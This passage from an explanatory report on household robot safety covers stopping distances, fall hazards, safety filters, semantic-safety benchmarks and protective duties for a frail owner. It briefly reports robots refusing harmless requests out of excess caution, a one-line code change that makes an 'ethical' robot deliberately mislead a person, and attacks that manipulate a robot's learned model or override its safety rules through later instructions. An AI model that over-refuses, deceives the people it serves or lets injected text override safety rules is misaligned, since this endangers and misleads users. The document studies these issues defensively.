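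Home humanoids need the same measurements. NEO's soft suit and force-limiting tendons are sensible features, but descriptions of them don't give a force in newtons that the owner's family could compare with a limit. A lawsuit alleges that Figure's robot could break a human skull, but the claim is disputed, and it is neither a court's finding nor the record of an injury. A published impact test would be more useful to a buyer than either side's statements if it reported the force, the robot's speed and pose, and the part of the body hit.

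### Stopping in the hall

Low speed also gives the robot time to avoid contact. Adding the reaction time to the earlier braking formula gives a stopping distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *t* is the reaction time, from the sensor's first signal to the first braking, and *a* is the deceleration. Suppose that *t* is 0.5 s and *a* is 2 m/s². The owner steps out of the bathroom 1 m ahead of the robot and walks towards it at 0.8 m/s without noticing it. She keeps walking until it has stopped.

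| Robot's speed | Robot's stopping distance | Distance she walks meanwhile | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.80 m | 1.55 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.60 m | 0.91 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.17 m | 0.52 m | 0.69 m |

At 1 m/s the robot hits her, although it could have stopped within the metre if she had stood still. At 0.5 m/s it stops 9 cm short of her. At the lower speeds, most of the distance is covered during the reaction time, so a faster sensor helps more than stronger brakes. A remote operator who has to notice her on a headset may well need a full second, and at 1 m/s the robot would reach her before it began to brake.

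Stronger brakes also have a limit, because braking too hard tips the robot over. If the front wheels are 20 cm ahead of the robot's centre of mass, and the centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the robot tips forwards at a deceleration of about 9.8 × 0.20/0.90 ≈ 2.2 m/s², only slightly more than the 2 m/s² at which it already brakes. Legged robots may need even more room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, for its four-legged RBQ, gives a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes and uneven floors.

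Many robots monitor the space around them with laser scanners. The scanners in the base of Care-O-bot 4, a German service robot, cover all 360 degrees, and the robot stops immediately if they detect an obstacle near the base, according to *Care-O-bot 4 Safety*. A flat scan at that height detects the owner's ankles but may miss her head as she bends over the robot. In a hall 1 m wide, a wall or a person is also nearly always close, so a robot that stops for every nearby obstacle will spend much of the day blocking her way.

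A better arrangement for a home has two zones. In the outer zone, the robot slows down. In the inner zone, it may keep moving at a speed that would keep any contact within the limits, and it stops only if she is in its path or could be trapped. At 0.3 m/s, even the whole robot would be below the table's limit of 0.43 m/s. Beside a wall, it would have to slow to 0.16 m/s, and further once someone has worked out a limit for brittle bones.

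### A stop that spills

A protective stop can also spill what the robot is carrying. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) had a robot arm swing a cylindrical container, 80 mm wide and filled with water to a height of 100 mm. They triggered an emergency stop near the fastest point of the movement, at roughly 0.5 m/s. One controller stopped the arm as quickly as it could without jerking. The stop took 0.73 s, the water surface tilted by 22.3 degrees, and the water spilled.

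The paper's own controller models the water as a pendulum hanging inside the container, with the surface always at right angles to the rod. It continually recalculates the fastest stop that keeps the tilt within a set limit, here 5 degrees. The arm stopped in 0.87 s, with a tilt of 5.3 degrees. That was 0.14 s longer than in the earlier run, and the extra time was enough to keep the water in. If the arm slowed evenly in both runs, it travelled only about 3 cm further in the gentler one.

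The method is harder to use in a kitchen because it needs to know how the liquid moves. When the researchers deliberately made the pendulum 50% too long, the tilt rose to 8.1 degrees. They also note that coffee mugs often have complicated shapes that the model may not fit. The controller assumes that the arm is free to move in any direction as it slows and that no direction is more dangerous than another, but the owner may be sitting on one side of the cup.

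*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) extends this experiment to a hypothetical robot that makes the same delivery twice, once with an empty container and once with one full of water. Each time, a person steps in front of it. The usual stop works with the empty container but throws water at the person from the full one. A gentler stop could avoid both hitting and splashing the person, but only if the robot starts it earlier, so the robot has to know what it is carrying before anything goes wrong. The paper also notes that the original test used a fixed arm, whereas on a moving robot the base would be slowing too.

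This supports the hazard table's use of a lidded, half-full mug for the example household. A lid works even if the robot has misjudged the liquid, and it also lets the robot brake hard for the cat.

### When the robot has to balance

A robot on two legs uses power to stay upright. If it weighs 30 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the energy it can lose in a fall is

*E* = *mgh* = 30 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 265 joules.

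The permitted knock to the chest puts only 280²/(2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules into the body. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the floor and the robot's own frame would absorb most of the energy of a fall, but even 1% of that energy would be too much for her chest. If the robot toppled like a stiff pole 1.7 m tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s.

The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's main concern is falling. Prather and Keller warn that after a catastrophic failure, a machine of over 60 kg is likely to tumble or slump, trapping whatever is underneath, "including pets, toddlers, or the elderly". The group says engineers must assume that a humanoid is unstable even with its joints locked. To recover its balance, the robot may need to step quickly or swing an arm, which could hit someone. The group concludes that makers of balancing robots cannot eliminate the hazard of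 a fall and can only reduce the risk and judge what remains.

Existing standards offer little help with robots that have to balance. According to the study group, most are written for robots with a base that is fixed or stands by itself. ISO 13482 calls for manufacturers to minimise overturning and falling, and refers them to tests for wheelchairs. The missing performance level for a humanoid's stop, which Ding and colleagues encountered with the Unitree G1, is part of the same problem. The study group argues that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because whether a robot stays up depends on what it is doing, carrying and standing on. Its success rate at a given task would be more useful. When the group reported in September 2025, no standard method existed for testing this, although an ISO working group had begun work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots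 that balance.

The group sketches a scale for how well a robot behaves when someone presses the emergency stop or the power fails. The crudest robot cuts power to every part at once. A slightly better one applies its brakes. Further up the scale, the robot curls up to cover its dangerous edges and take up less room, whatever is around it. A more capable robot looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position, if possible with enough reserve power in its joints to do this after the main supply fails. The best robot always holds itself so that it would fall away from people if it collapsed.

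That last behaviour is the right aim for a frail owner but may be impossible in her hall. If she is in front of the robot, the boy is behind it and there is a wall on either side, it has nowhere safe to fall. Two of the tests the group proposes would be especially informative for her. In one, the robot must keep its balance while handing something to a person or guiding them. In the other, testers make it fall and measure how hard it hits.

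### Touching her on purpose

The contact limits are designed for accidental touching. But some of the help the owner might want requires touching her, and a robot that can exert very little force is safe partly because it can't give that help.

Lifting shows the conflict most clearly. If she weighs 55 kg, getting her out of bed without her help takes about 540 newtons, but the limit for sustained contact with the chest is 140 newtons. Even if she does two-thirds of the work, the robot has to supply 180 newtons. A broad sling could spread that force enough not to hurt, which suggests that the force limit is the wrong test for this job. A manufacturer would have to look at pressure on the skin, strain on the joints and what happens if the robot loses power with her in its arms. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* lists domestic consumer products and equipment for lifting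 people among the exclusions from the industrial standard, ISO 10218-1, and Prather and Keller say that helping an elderly person out of bed is beyond the collaborative standard.

Dressing takes much less force, but the robot must be more careful about where it applies that force. A pull of 50 newtons on the wrist is well below the chest limit, yet it can put a torque of 25 newton metres on a shoulder half a metre away. Contact limits for skin and flesh don't cover torque on a joint. If a sleeve catches on her elbow and the robot halts with the cuff still in its grip, she is attached to a 30 kg machine by her cardigan and may fall when she turns away, so the robot should open its hand. But if it is carrying hot tea, or she is leaning on that hand, opening it could scald her or make her fall. The safe way to stop depends on what the robot is holding or supporting, so one emergency routine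 cannot serve all three tasks.

Steadying her seems easier, because she could hold the robot and let go whenever she liked. But the robot is too light. With its wheels 20 cm from its centre of mass, a sideways pull at a height of 0.9 m tips it over at

30 × 9.8 × 0.20/0.90 ≈ 65 newtons,

about the weight of a 7 kg shopping bag. If she grabbed it during a stumble, she could pull it down on top of herself. To resist a pull of 200 newtons, it would have to weigh about 92 kg or have wheels 61 cm out from its centre, and then it would no longer fit in the hall. The heavier robot would also hit her harder in a collision.

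The owner should not lean on the robot unless the manufacturer has designed and tested it as a support. A rail screwed to the wall is a better support, and the robot can bring her the walking frame.

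## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits

Making a robot light, slow and padded limits how hard it can hit someone, but not where it goes or what it picks up, so it could still put a metal bowl in the microwave. In the example household, a vision-language-action model trained on examples makes these decisions. Nobody can prove that such a network always acts safely, but engineers can add a simpler component that checks each movement the network outputs, and prove some properties of that component.

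### From a request to a movement

Suppose the owner asks for a glass of water. A typical robot handles the request in five stages:

1. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the room and the people in it.
2. Memory holds what the cameras no longer see, such as the glass by the sink.
3. A planner breaks the request into steps: go to the kitchen, pick up the glass, fill it, bring it back.
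4. The vision-language-action model turns each step and the latest images into a short run of arm, hand and wheel movements.
5. Motor control adjusts the motors many times a second so that the joints follow those movements.

The movement changes the room, the cameras record the change, and the cycle starts again. Some robots merge several stages into one network. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's current system, which uses two separate large models. A reasoning model, ER 2, talks to people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, and a vision-language-action model moves the body. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a smaller vision-language-action model that runs on the robot.

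A proof needs an exact statement of what must always be true. An engineer can write one for motor control, such as "this joint never turns faster than one radian per second", but nobody can write one for perception, because no formula specifies which images show a boy under a blanket. Testing covers only a sample of homes and situations. Errors also build up. A clumsy grip changes the next image, and the network may soon receive images unlike any in its training.

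Checking each stage separately doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe. Tsai and colleagues point out that passing a check shows only that an action satisfied one version of the requirement, given the evidence available at the time. For example, a family may want the robot never to spill hot tea on anyone, including the cat. If the programmed rule covers only people, the robot can scald the cat and still pass every check.

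In the model card for the reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also cautions users against using its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. On a plain reading, that rules out looking after an 82-year-old woman with brittle bones.

### How a safety filter works

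A safety filter sits between the learned model and the motors. Its designer first defines a safe set, which contains every state of the robot and its surroundings that counts as safe. A barrier function, *h*, then measures how far the current state is from the edge of this set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the owner, a simple choice is

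*h* = distance to her − 0.5 m.

The robot has to be able to approach her, so *h* may fall, but not too fast:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is the rate of change of *h*, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. Even if it always approaches as fast as the rule permits, *h* shrinks as *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays inside.

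Many times a second, the filter receives the model's proposed command and finds the closest command that satisfies this condition. If the proposal already satisfies it, the filter passes it on unchanged. The filter doesn't depend on how the model computes its commands, so it works with any learned controller.

In this example, the robot has a top speed of 1 m/s and drives straight towards the owner. The table gives its highest permitted speed for two values of α. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) used the lower value, 0.25 per second, on a four-legged robot. In the last column, the owner is walking towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, and her speed counts towards the limit on how fast the two may approach each other. A negative speed means that the robot must back away.

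| Distance to her | *h* | α = 0.25, she sits still | α = 1, she sits still | α = 1, she walks towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m | 0.63 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 0.38 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.13 m/s | 0.5 m/s | −0.3 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.03 m/s | 0.1 m/s | −0.7 m/s |

A small α makes the robot very slow. With α = 0.25, it needs more than four seconds to get from 2 m to 1 m away from her. A large α lets it drive faster but requires harder braking. A robot driving exactly at the limit must decelerate at α times its speed, so if it is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s², α can be at most 2. The limit applies only to movement towards her, so the robot may drive past her faster than it may approach her.

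This filter would also prevent the robot from handing her the glass, because it keeps the robot at least 0.5 m away from her. For a handover, the designer needs a different safe set that permits contact at low speeds her body can tolerate.

### Reachability and backup controllers

The barrier condition is only useful if the robot can always obey it. Reachability analysis checks this by working backwards from the accident to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it, if everything else behaves as badly as the designer thinks possible. The filter then keeps the robot out of these states. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a robot that can only brake needs a gap of at least 1.55 m at 1 m/s to avoid a collision if the owner keeps walking towards it.

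That example has only two variables, the gap and the speed, so a computer that tries 50 values of each has 2,500 combinations to check. Two arms with seven joints each have 28 variables, a position and a speed for every joint, which makes about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Engineers therefore use approximations, some of them learned. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a reachability-based filter that takes its constraint in words, such as "avoid the [obstacle]". Its three simulated tasks are picking up a block, wiping and stacking. In the stacking task, the constraint sets the order of the coloured blocks, and the robot breaks it unless the filter intervenes. This is more flexible than writing a new equation for every obstacle, but because the filter relies on a learned interpretation of words and images, its safety must again be established partly by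 testing.

Another way to make sure that a safe response exists is to keep a backup controller ready. This is a simple program that can bring the robot to a safe state, for example by slowing gently and putting the glass on the nearest table. Because it does so little, engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than the learned model. Before each movement, a monitor predicts where the movement will lead and whether the backup could still take over from there. The robot makes the movement only if it could; otherwise the backup takes over at once, while it can still bring the robot to a safe state.

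All these methods give real proofs, but each proof depends on assumptions that a home can easily break.

| The proof assumes that | In the owner's flat, this fails if |
|---|---|
| the barrier describes the real danger | it measures the distance from the robot to her but ignores the hot pan in its hand |
| the robot detects a danger before reaching it | she steps out of the bathroom right in front of the robot |
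| measured positions are accurate and recent | a reading is half a second old and she has walked 40 cm since |
| the robot moves as its model predicts | the kitchen floor is wet, or a full bucket makes braking slower |
| the robot starts inside the safe set | someone switches it on while she is leaning on it |
| a safe command always exists | she walks towards it and there is a wall behind it |
| the filter acts in time and nothing bypasses it | its computer freezes, or the model can reach the motors by another route |

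The assumption that a safe command always exists is easy to satisfy when the danger doesn't move. In the experiments by Ravichandran and colleagues, the filter could always command the robot to stand still. Standing still isn't enough in the hall, where the owner may walk into a stationary robot.

### When the danger lies in meaning

A distance rule cannot prevent every danger. A robot can put a metal cup in a microwave or carry a lit candle under a balloon without any collision. Roboticists call the ability to avoid such dangers semantic safety, because it depends on what objects are and do, as well as where they are.

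In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a robot-arm filter that handles some of these cases. The robot first maps the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects. For each object, a language model then judges whether it is dangerous to hold the item in the robot's hand above, below or around that object, whether the robot should be more careful near it, and whether the hand may rotate. The filter turns these answers into limits on movement. If the robot is holding a cup of water near a laptop, for example, the filter extends the laptop's shape upwards into a column that the cup may not enter. It also reduces the permitted approach speed to a quarter near objects that call for caution.

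People steered the arm by remote control along 40 paths for each version of the filter. The table gives the average share of time the arm spent breaking at least one limit.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water near books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle near a laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Knife near balloons and paper towels | 49% | 31% | 0% |

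In separate kitchen trials with learned controllers, the filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. In a bottle-moving task, human operators completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it. A company could therefore put the same filter between a remote operator and the owner's robot.

The researchers counted only violations of limits that their own system had generated, so the zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the language model missed a danger, there was no limit for the arm to break. On a separate set of over 50 known constraints, the model found 99% of the real ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. The researchers had adjusted their prompt until it did well on this set, so performance in a new kitchen could be worse. The filter treated the limit on rotation only as a penalty to be balanced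 against other aims, so the proof doesn't cover tipping the cup. The experiments also assumed that nothing moved except the arm and what it held, which excludes moving pets such as a cat.

CORE, the system by Ravichandran and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a moving robot that has no prior information about the building. A model that interprets images infers what the scene requires, for example that the robot should keep clear of the area around a wet-floor sign. A second program finds the sign in the image. The system then marks the area on a map divided into 20 cm squares, and the barrier condition keeps the robot out of it.

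The researchers tested the filter in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the 60 trials, the robot's normal controller tried to drive somewhere unsafe, such as through a line of traffic cones. In the other half, the route was safe, so a good filter would let the robot through.

| Filter | Safe trips completed | Unsafe trips prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
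| Uses rules that a language model wrote in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Uses correct rules from the researchers | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Rules written in advance did badly because they were too general for the particular building. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE completed 13 of 15 safe trips and prevented 13 of 15 unsafe ones. The barrier enforced every correctly placed boundary in these trials. The failures came from the learned parts, which misread the scene or put the boundary in the wrong place. In two simulated trials, the image model detected the danger too late.

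The model the researchers chose had an average delay of 4.1 seconds, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 2 m. It correctly judged 85% of the unsafe areas in a set of 100 images. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but scored only 67%, and another model scored 73% despite reasoning for an average of 26.6 seconds.

The researchers also calculated a guarantee that a robot using CORE would complete at least 90% of its trips without entering an unsafe area. This assumes that the robot starts with 4 m of safe space around it and that the image model spots danger as well as it did on those 100 images. Such a figure is unusual and useful, but 90% would be far too low for the owner's home. If the robot made 40 trips a day, it could enter an unsafe area on four of them without breaking the guarantee.

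### Testing whether models know what is dangerous

The learned parts caused the failures, so it matters how well they recognise danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), measures this using robot camera images and reports from about 100 US hospitals. The researchers could not stage real accidents, so a language model suggested dangerous changes to ordinary photographs, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the changes. The language model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for each scene. The full collection has 2.9 million instructions, but the test has only 2,273 questions, and people labelled only 1,140 of them.

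The same process also produces safety rules. For each harmful instruction, the language model writes a rule that would prevent it, and a program merges the rules into a list called a constitution. The model then looks for situations where a rule gives a bad result and amends the rule. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version refers to minimising harm. Engineers use the list by putting it at the start of the model's instructions.

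The best list raised the model's average score across two conditions from 58.6% to 84.3%. In normal use, the model agreed with people on 83.6% of questions without a list and 87.7% with the best one. When the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, the list raised its score from 33.6% to 80.9%, so the list mainly helped when the model had been given this instruction. The comparison favours the lists, because without one the model had to answer a vaguer question. Asimov's original three laws scored 85.1% in normal use.

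Even with the best list of rules, or constitution, the model's answers differed from people's on about one question in eight. That list has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so the owner's family would probably not check it. A list of 32 rules, less than a twentieth as long, averaged 82.3% agreement. In a live trial with another list, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that theirs are unsuitable where a robot needs a safety guarantee.

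*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the next version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. In one scenario that would worry this family, taken from a real accident, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how serious it is and predict what a proposed action would do.

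The three strongest models of September 2025 named the type of injury correctly in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. On video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. A home robot relies on its cameras, so the video result is more relevant to its owner. In the image test, each model received a physical limit of the robot, such as the weight it can lift, and had to point to objects the robot could handle safely. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse. Training a model on only 200 examples brought its violation rate below that of every other model tested, so at least part of the weakness is easy to correct.

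Newer models may well do better. Parada reports that ER 2 is Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. The company has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to other parts of the robot's software and asks a person for help when it is unsure. However, the developer is evaluating its own model, and asking for help makes the owner safer only if someone responds.

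*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models notice a household robot doing something unsafe, and argues that such monitoring lags behind robots' ability to do chores. *HomeGuard* (2026) presents a safeguard that looks for risks arising from the context of a household task. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised uses. A care robot also needs to know about care, including how easily a fall can break the owner's hip, which a model trained on ordinary housework might never have to consider.

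### The right rule and a way to obey it

In a position paper that reports no new experiments, Tsai and colleagues argue that the separate safeguards leave gaps between them. They call for "open-world safety", meaning that a household robot should continue to meet its safety requirements in situations its developers did not foresee, even when it can't finish the job.

The paper's main example is a request to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass jug near the edge of the table. The robot recognises both objects, and its arm touches only the lamp. Every collision check passes, but the cord pulls the jug to the floor. The paper calls the missing property validity. Protection is valid when the active constraints express what safety requires in the present situation. If the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another side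 or ask. If it is still unsure, it should leave the lamp alone or move it only in a way that would be safe whether or not the cord is caught.

Whether an action is valid also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot wipes up raw chicken juice, and the owner calls it away while it is rinsing the cloth. An hour later she asks it to wipe the table. The folded cloth looks clean and may even be marked "rinsed" on the task list. Under the paper's approach, the ban on using that cloth would remain until the robot has evidence that this same cloth is clean. Many robots' memories are designed for the current task and may drop such a fact once the task changes.

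The other property, viability, means that the robot can still do something safe. A robot carrying a full mug is no longer viable once it is too late to stop gently. Whether it can stop in time depends on the whole delay between a change in the room and a change in the robot's motion, including time spent on movements that the model has already sent to the motors. The paper suggests combining a fast layer that reacts at once with a slower one that reasons about the scene. But the fast layer may then have to react before the slower one has detected that the mug is full or hot.

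Correcting a robot's safety constraints can rule out its fallback action. If the robot detects that a mug it had classified as empty is full of hot tea, its constraints become valid, but it can no longer rely on an abrupt stop, which could spill the tea.

Better reasoning can't make up for a missing sensor. For example, a hot glass may look the same as a cold one. The paper notes that robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, receive colour images, depth and readings from their own joints, but no temperature readings. The paper proposes tests in which the task stays the same and only the dangerous property changes, such as the glass's temperature or the route of the cord. If the robot behaves identically in both cases, it has not taken the danger into account.

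Tsai and colleagues argue that more capable robots won't make these problems go away, because every robot eventually reaches the limit of its abilities and must be safe there too. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to put it down out of the child's reach. Their argument is convincing, but they say less about the drawbacks of caution. A robot that treats every uncertainty as a danger will refuse many harmless requests. In experiments by Brunke and colleagues, four out of every ten constraints that the language model generated were unnecessary. If the robot won't fetch a vase because it can't see behind it, the owner may climb on a chair to get it herself.

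### Who may change a safety rule

A robot can receive both safety rules and requests in ordinary language. For example, the owner might tell it to stay out of the bathroom, while her grandson asks it to fetch a towel from there. According to Tsai and colleagues, the grandson's request is a valid proposal for a task but does not change the rule. The robot can bring a towel from the hall cupboard instead.

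Most vision-language-action models can't reliably distinguish a safety rule from a task. They receive both in the same instruction, where later text can override a rule given at the start. The paper proposes giving the model the task and the safety rule through separate inputs, with a check outside the model on who may change the rule. Exceptions should also be narrow, so that permission to enter the bathroom once doesn't lift the ban on handling medicine. It is not yet known whether a model would keep the two inputs apart after further training or during a long conversation.

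A warning label or a worrying image can alert the robot to a danger, but should not change its rules. In the example household, a sensible arrangement would let the owner decide which rooms the robot may enter and let guests request tasks within those rules. Nobody in the home should be able to raise the force and speed limits, because the owner could agree to a higher limit without knowing how much force her bones can withstand.

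If the owner bans the robot from the bathroom in the morning and calls it in that afternoon, she may have changed her mind or forgotten the ban. She has the authority to give both orders, so the robot can't find out which happened by checking who is speaking. It can remind her of the ban and ask whether she wants to lift it.

### Commands from outsiders

A command can also come from someone who has no right to give one, or from a learned model that an attacker has manipulated. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They tested a second model as a checker in seven driving situations where an attack on the main model had succeeded, but they did not build the complete system. Some versions caught all seven bad commands, while others caught only five. Seven cases are too few to establish a failure rate, since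 a checker that misses a third of bad commands would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

A second model can also share the first one's mistakes, especially if both rely on the same camera. Checking who sent a command helps against strangers but not against dangerous commands from people with permission, such as a remote operator who hasn't noticed the boy behind the robot. Tsai and colleagues therefore assume that no other component can bypass the safety mechanism. To meet that assumption in the owner's robot, a separate controller with its own sensors should enforce the force and speed limits. Every command should pass through it, whether from the model, the family or the manufacturer, and neither internet messages nor updates to the learned model should be able to change those limits.

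## Writing down when and how the robot must protect its owner

Force limits, speed limits and safety filters restrict what the robot does, but protecting its owner also requires rules that state what the robot must do and by when.

The most famous attempt is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*. A robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The clause on inaction is a protective duty without limits, and an engineer who tried to program it would run into several problems:

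- It doesn't define harm. A broken hip counts, but a sleepless night or a third slice of cake might count too.
- It has no minimum risk. The owner may fall whenever she stands up, so a robot that took the law literally would keep her in her armchair, where she would slowly lose the strength to stand.
- It sets no limit on means. The robot could hide the kettle, lock the front door or hold her by the wrists. She couldn't forbid this, because Asimov's Second Law makes robots obey only those orders that are compatible with the First.
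- It covers everyone at once. If she slips in the hall while her grandson reaches for a hot pan, the robot must help both, and it has only one body.

### A robot that prevented harm

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) point out in *Towards an ethical robot* that nobody has seriously proposed running real robots on Asimov's laws, but their own experiment came close to his rule that a robot must not let a human come to harm through inaction. They put an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an arena with an imaginary hole in the floor. A second e-puck stood in for a human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. Every half second, a program called a consequence engine simulated about 30 possible movements of the first robot and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next 10 seconds.

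The paper explains the robot's choice with a simpler case of four movements. A danger score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's movement | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a movement that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the one that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves forward and to the right and bumps into the human, so it breaks the first half of Asimov's law to satisfy the second.

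When the robot had one stand-in to protect, it succeeded in every run. It moved into the stand-in's path, and the stand-in, also a robot, turned aside to avoid a collision. The owner might stumble over the robot instead, and because her bones are brittle, even a low-speed collision may deserve a score much higher than 4.

The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both of them 3 times and neither of them 14 times. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) explains that the robot had enough time to save one, but sometimes it started towards one stand-in, detected that the other was in danger too, and turned round. It recalculated twice a second, and nothing made it keep to its earlier choice.

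The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Even an arbitrary rule would probably have saved more stand-ins. A reader's comment under the post quotes a later Asimov novel, *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots break an exact tie at random and then stick to their choice. A home robot needs at least a rule like that. For instance, it could stay with the person it is already helping unless someone else is in much greater danger.

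The robot's task was also easier than a home robot's would be. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, the programmers had entered the hole's location, and the simulation ran on a laptop.

### The same mechanism turned against people

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily someone could misuse this mechanism. They had two 60 cm humanoids play a game with two buttons on the floor, only one of which brought a reward. One humanoid stood in for a human and didn't know which button was right. The other did know, and predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It rated each result for the human (*q*ₕ) and for itself (*q*ₑ). A single line of code turned these ratings into the score *q* that the robot tried to maximise:

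| Version | Score | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *q* = *q*ₕ | Pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*ₑ | Went to the right button itself and ignored the human |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*ₕ | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

The aggressive version worked because the robot could predict what the human wanted and how she would react to its advice. A robot that protects its owner would need similar information, such as when she is alone, which pills she takes and whether she usually follows its suggestions.

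Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server, but they doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. A manufacturer can still reduce the possible damage by giving the robot specific duties with fixed actions instead of a general score to maximise. Reversing a score for the owner's wellbeing would make the robot look for ways to hurt her, while reversing the duty to phone the family after a fall would only prevent the call, and a monthly drill would reveal the fault.

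### The parts of a protective duty

The rewritten promise about falls set a limit on how often the robot may fail. A protective duty has to specify what counts as fulfilling it. The duty needs six parts, and leaving any of them out brings back one of the problems with Asimov's law or creates a new one.

| Part | For a fall in the example household | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person has been on the floor for 10 seconds | The robot reacts to every wobble, or to nothing |
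| Required action | Phone the family, or the emergency service if they don't answer | The robot may try to lift her |
| Deadline | Two minutes after the trigger | A call the next morning would count |
| Exceptions | She answers and declines help | The robot phones when she is only looking for an earring under the sofa |
| Priority | Before any chore, but never above the force and speed limits | The robot finishes folding the towels |
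| End condition | She is up again, or someone has arrived to help | The robot keeps phoning while her daughter is kneeling beside her |

The trigger has to be something the robot can detect, such as "a person is on the floor" rather than "she is in danger", although the robot will sometimes get it wrong. The 10-second wait is a compromise, because a shorter one would cause more false alarms from a grandson playing on the carpet.

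### When, then, unless

Townsend, Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues at the University of York have developed SLEEC rules for writing down such duties. SLEEC stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules are meant to cover. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true". The "then" part can include a deadline, and each "unless" can have its own response.

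*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how lawyers, ethicists, carers, engineers and users can write these rules together. Its example is a robot that helps someone get dressed. The group starts with broad principles, such as privacy and autonomy, and finds something the robot can act on for each one. Asking for permission, for instance, can stand in for respecting autonomy if the robot can understand the answer.

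This leads to simple rules, and the group then looks for ways each could go wrong. For example, the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to, but the user may be undressed. The group therefore adds an exception that has the robot keep the curtains closed and explain why. The user may then become very upset that the robot won't obey, so the group adds another exception that has the robot open the curtains in that case. People make these trade-offs in advance, and the robot only carries them out.

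Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can list every exception. They suggest stopping when another round of questions would no longer increase confidence in the rule. This is sensible, but it relies on the people writing the rule to judge when it is complete. A group without anyone who has cared for a person with dementia might stop too soon.

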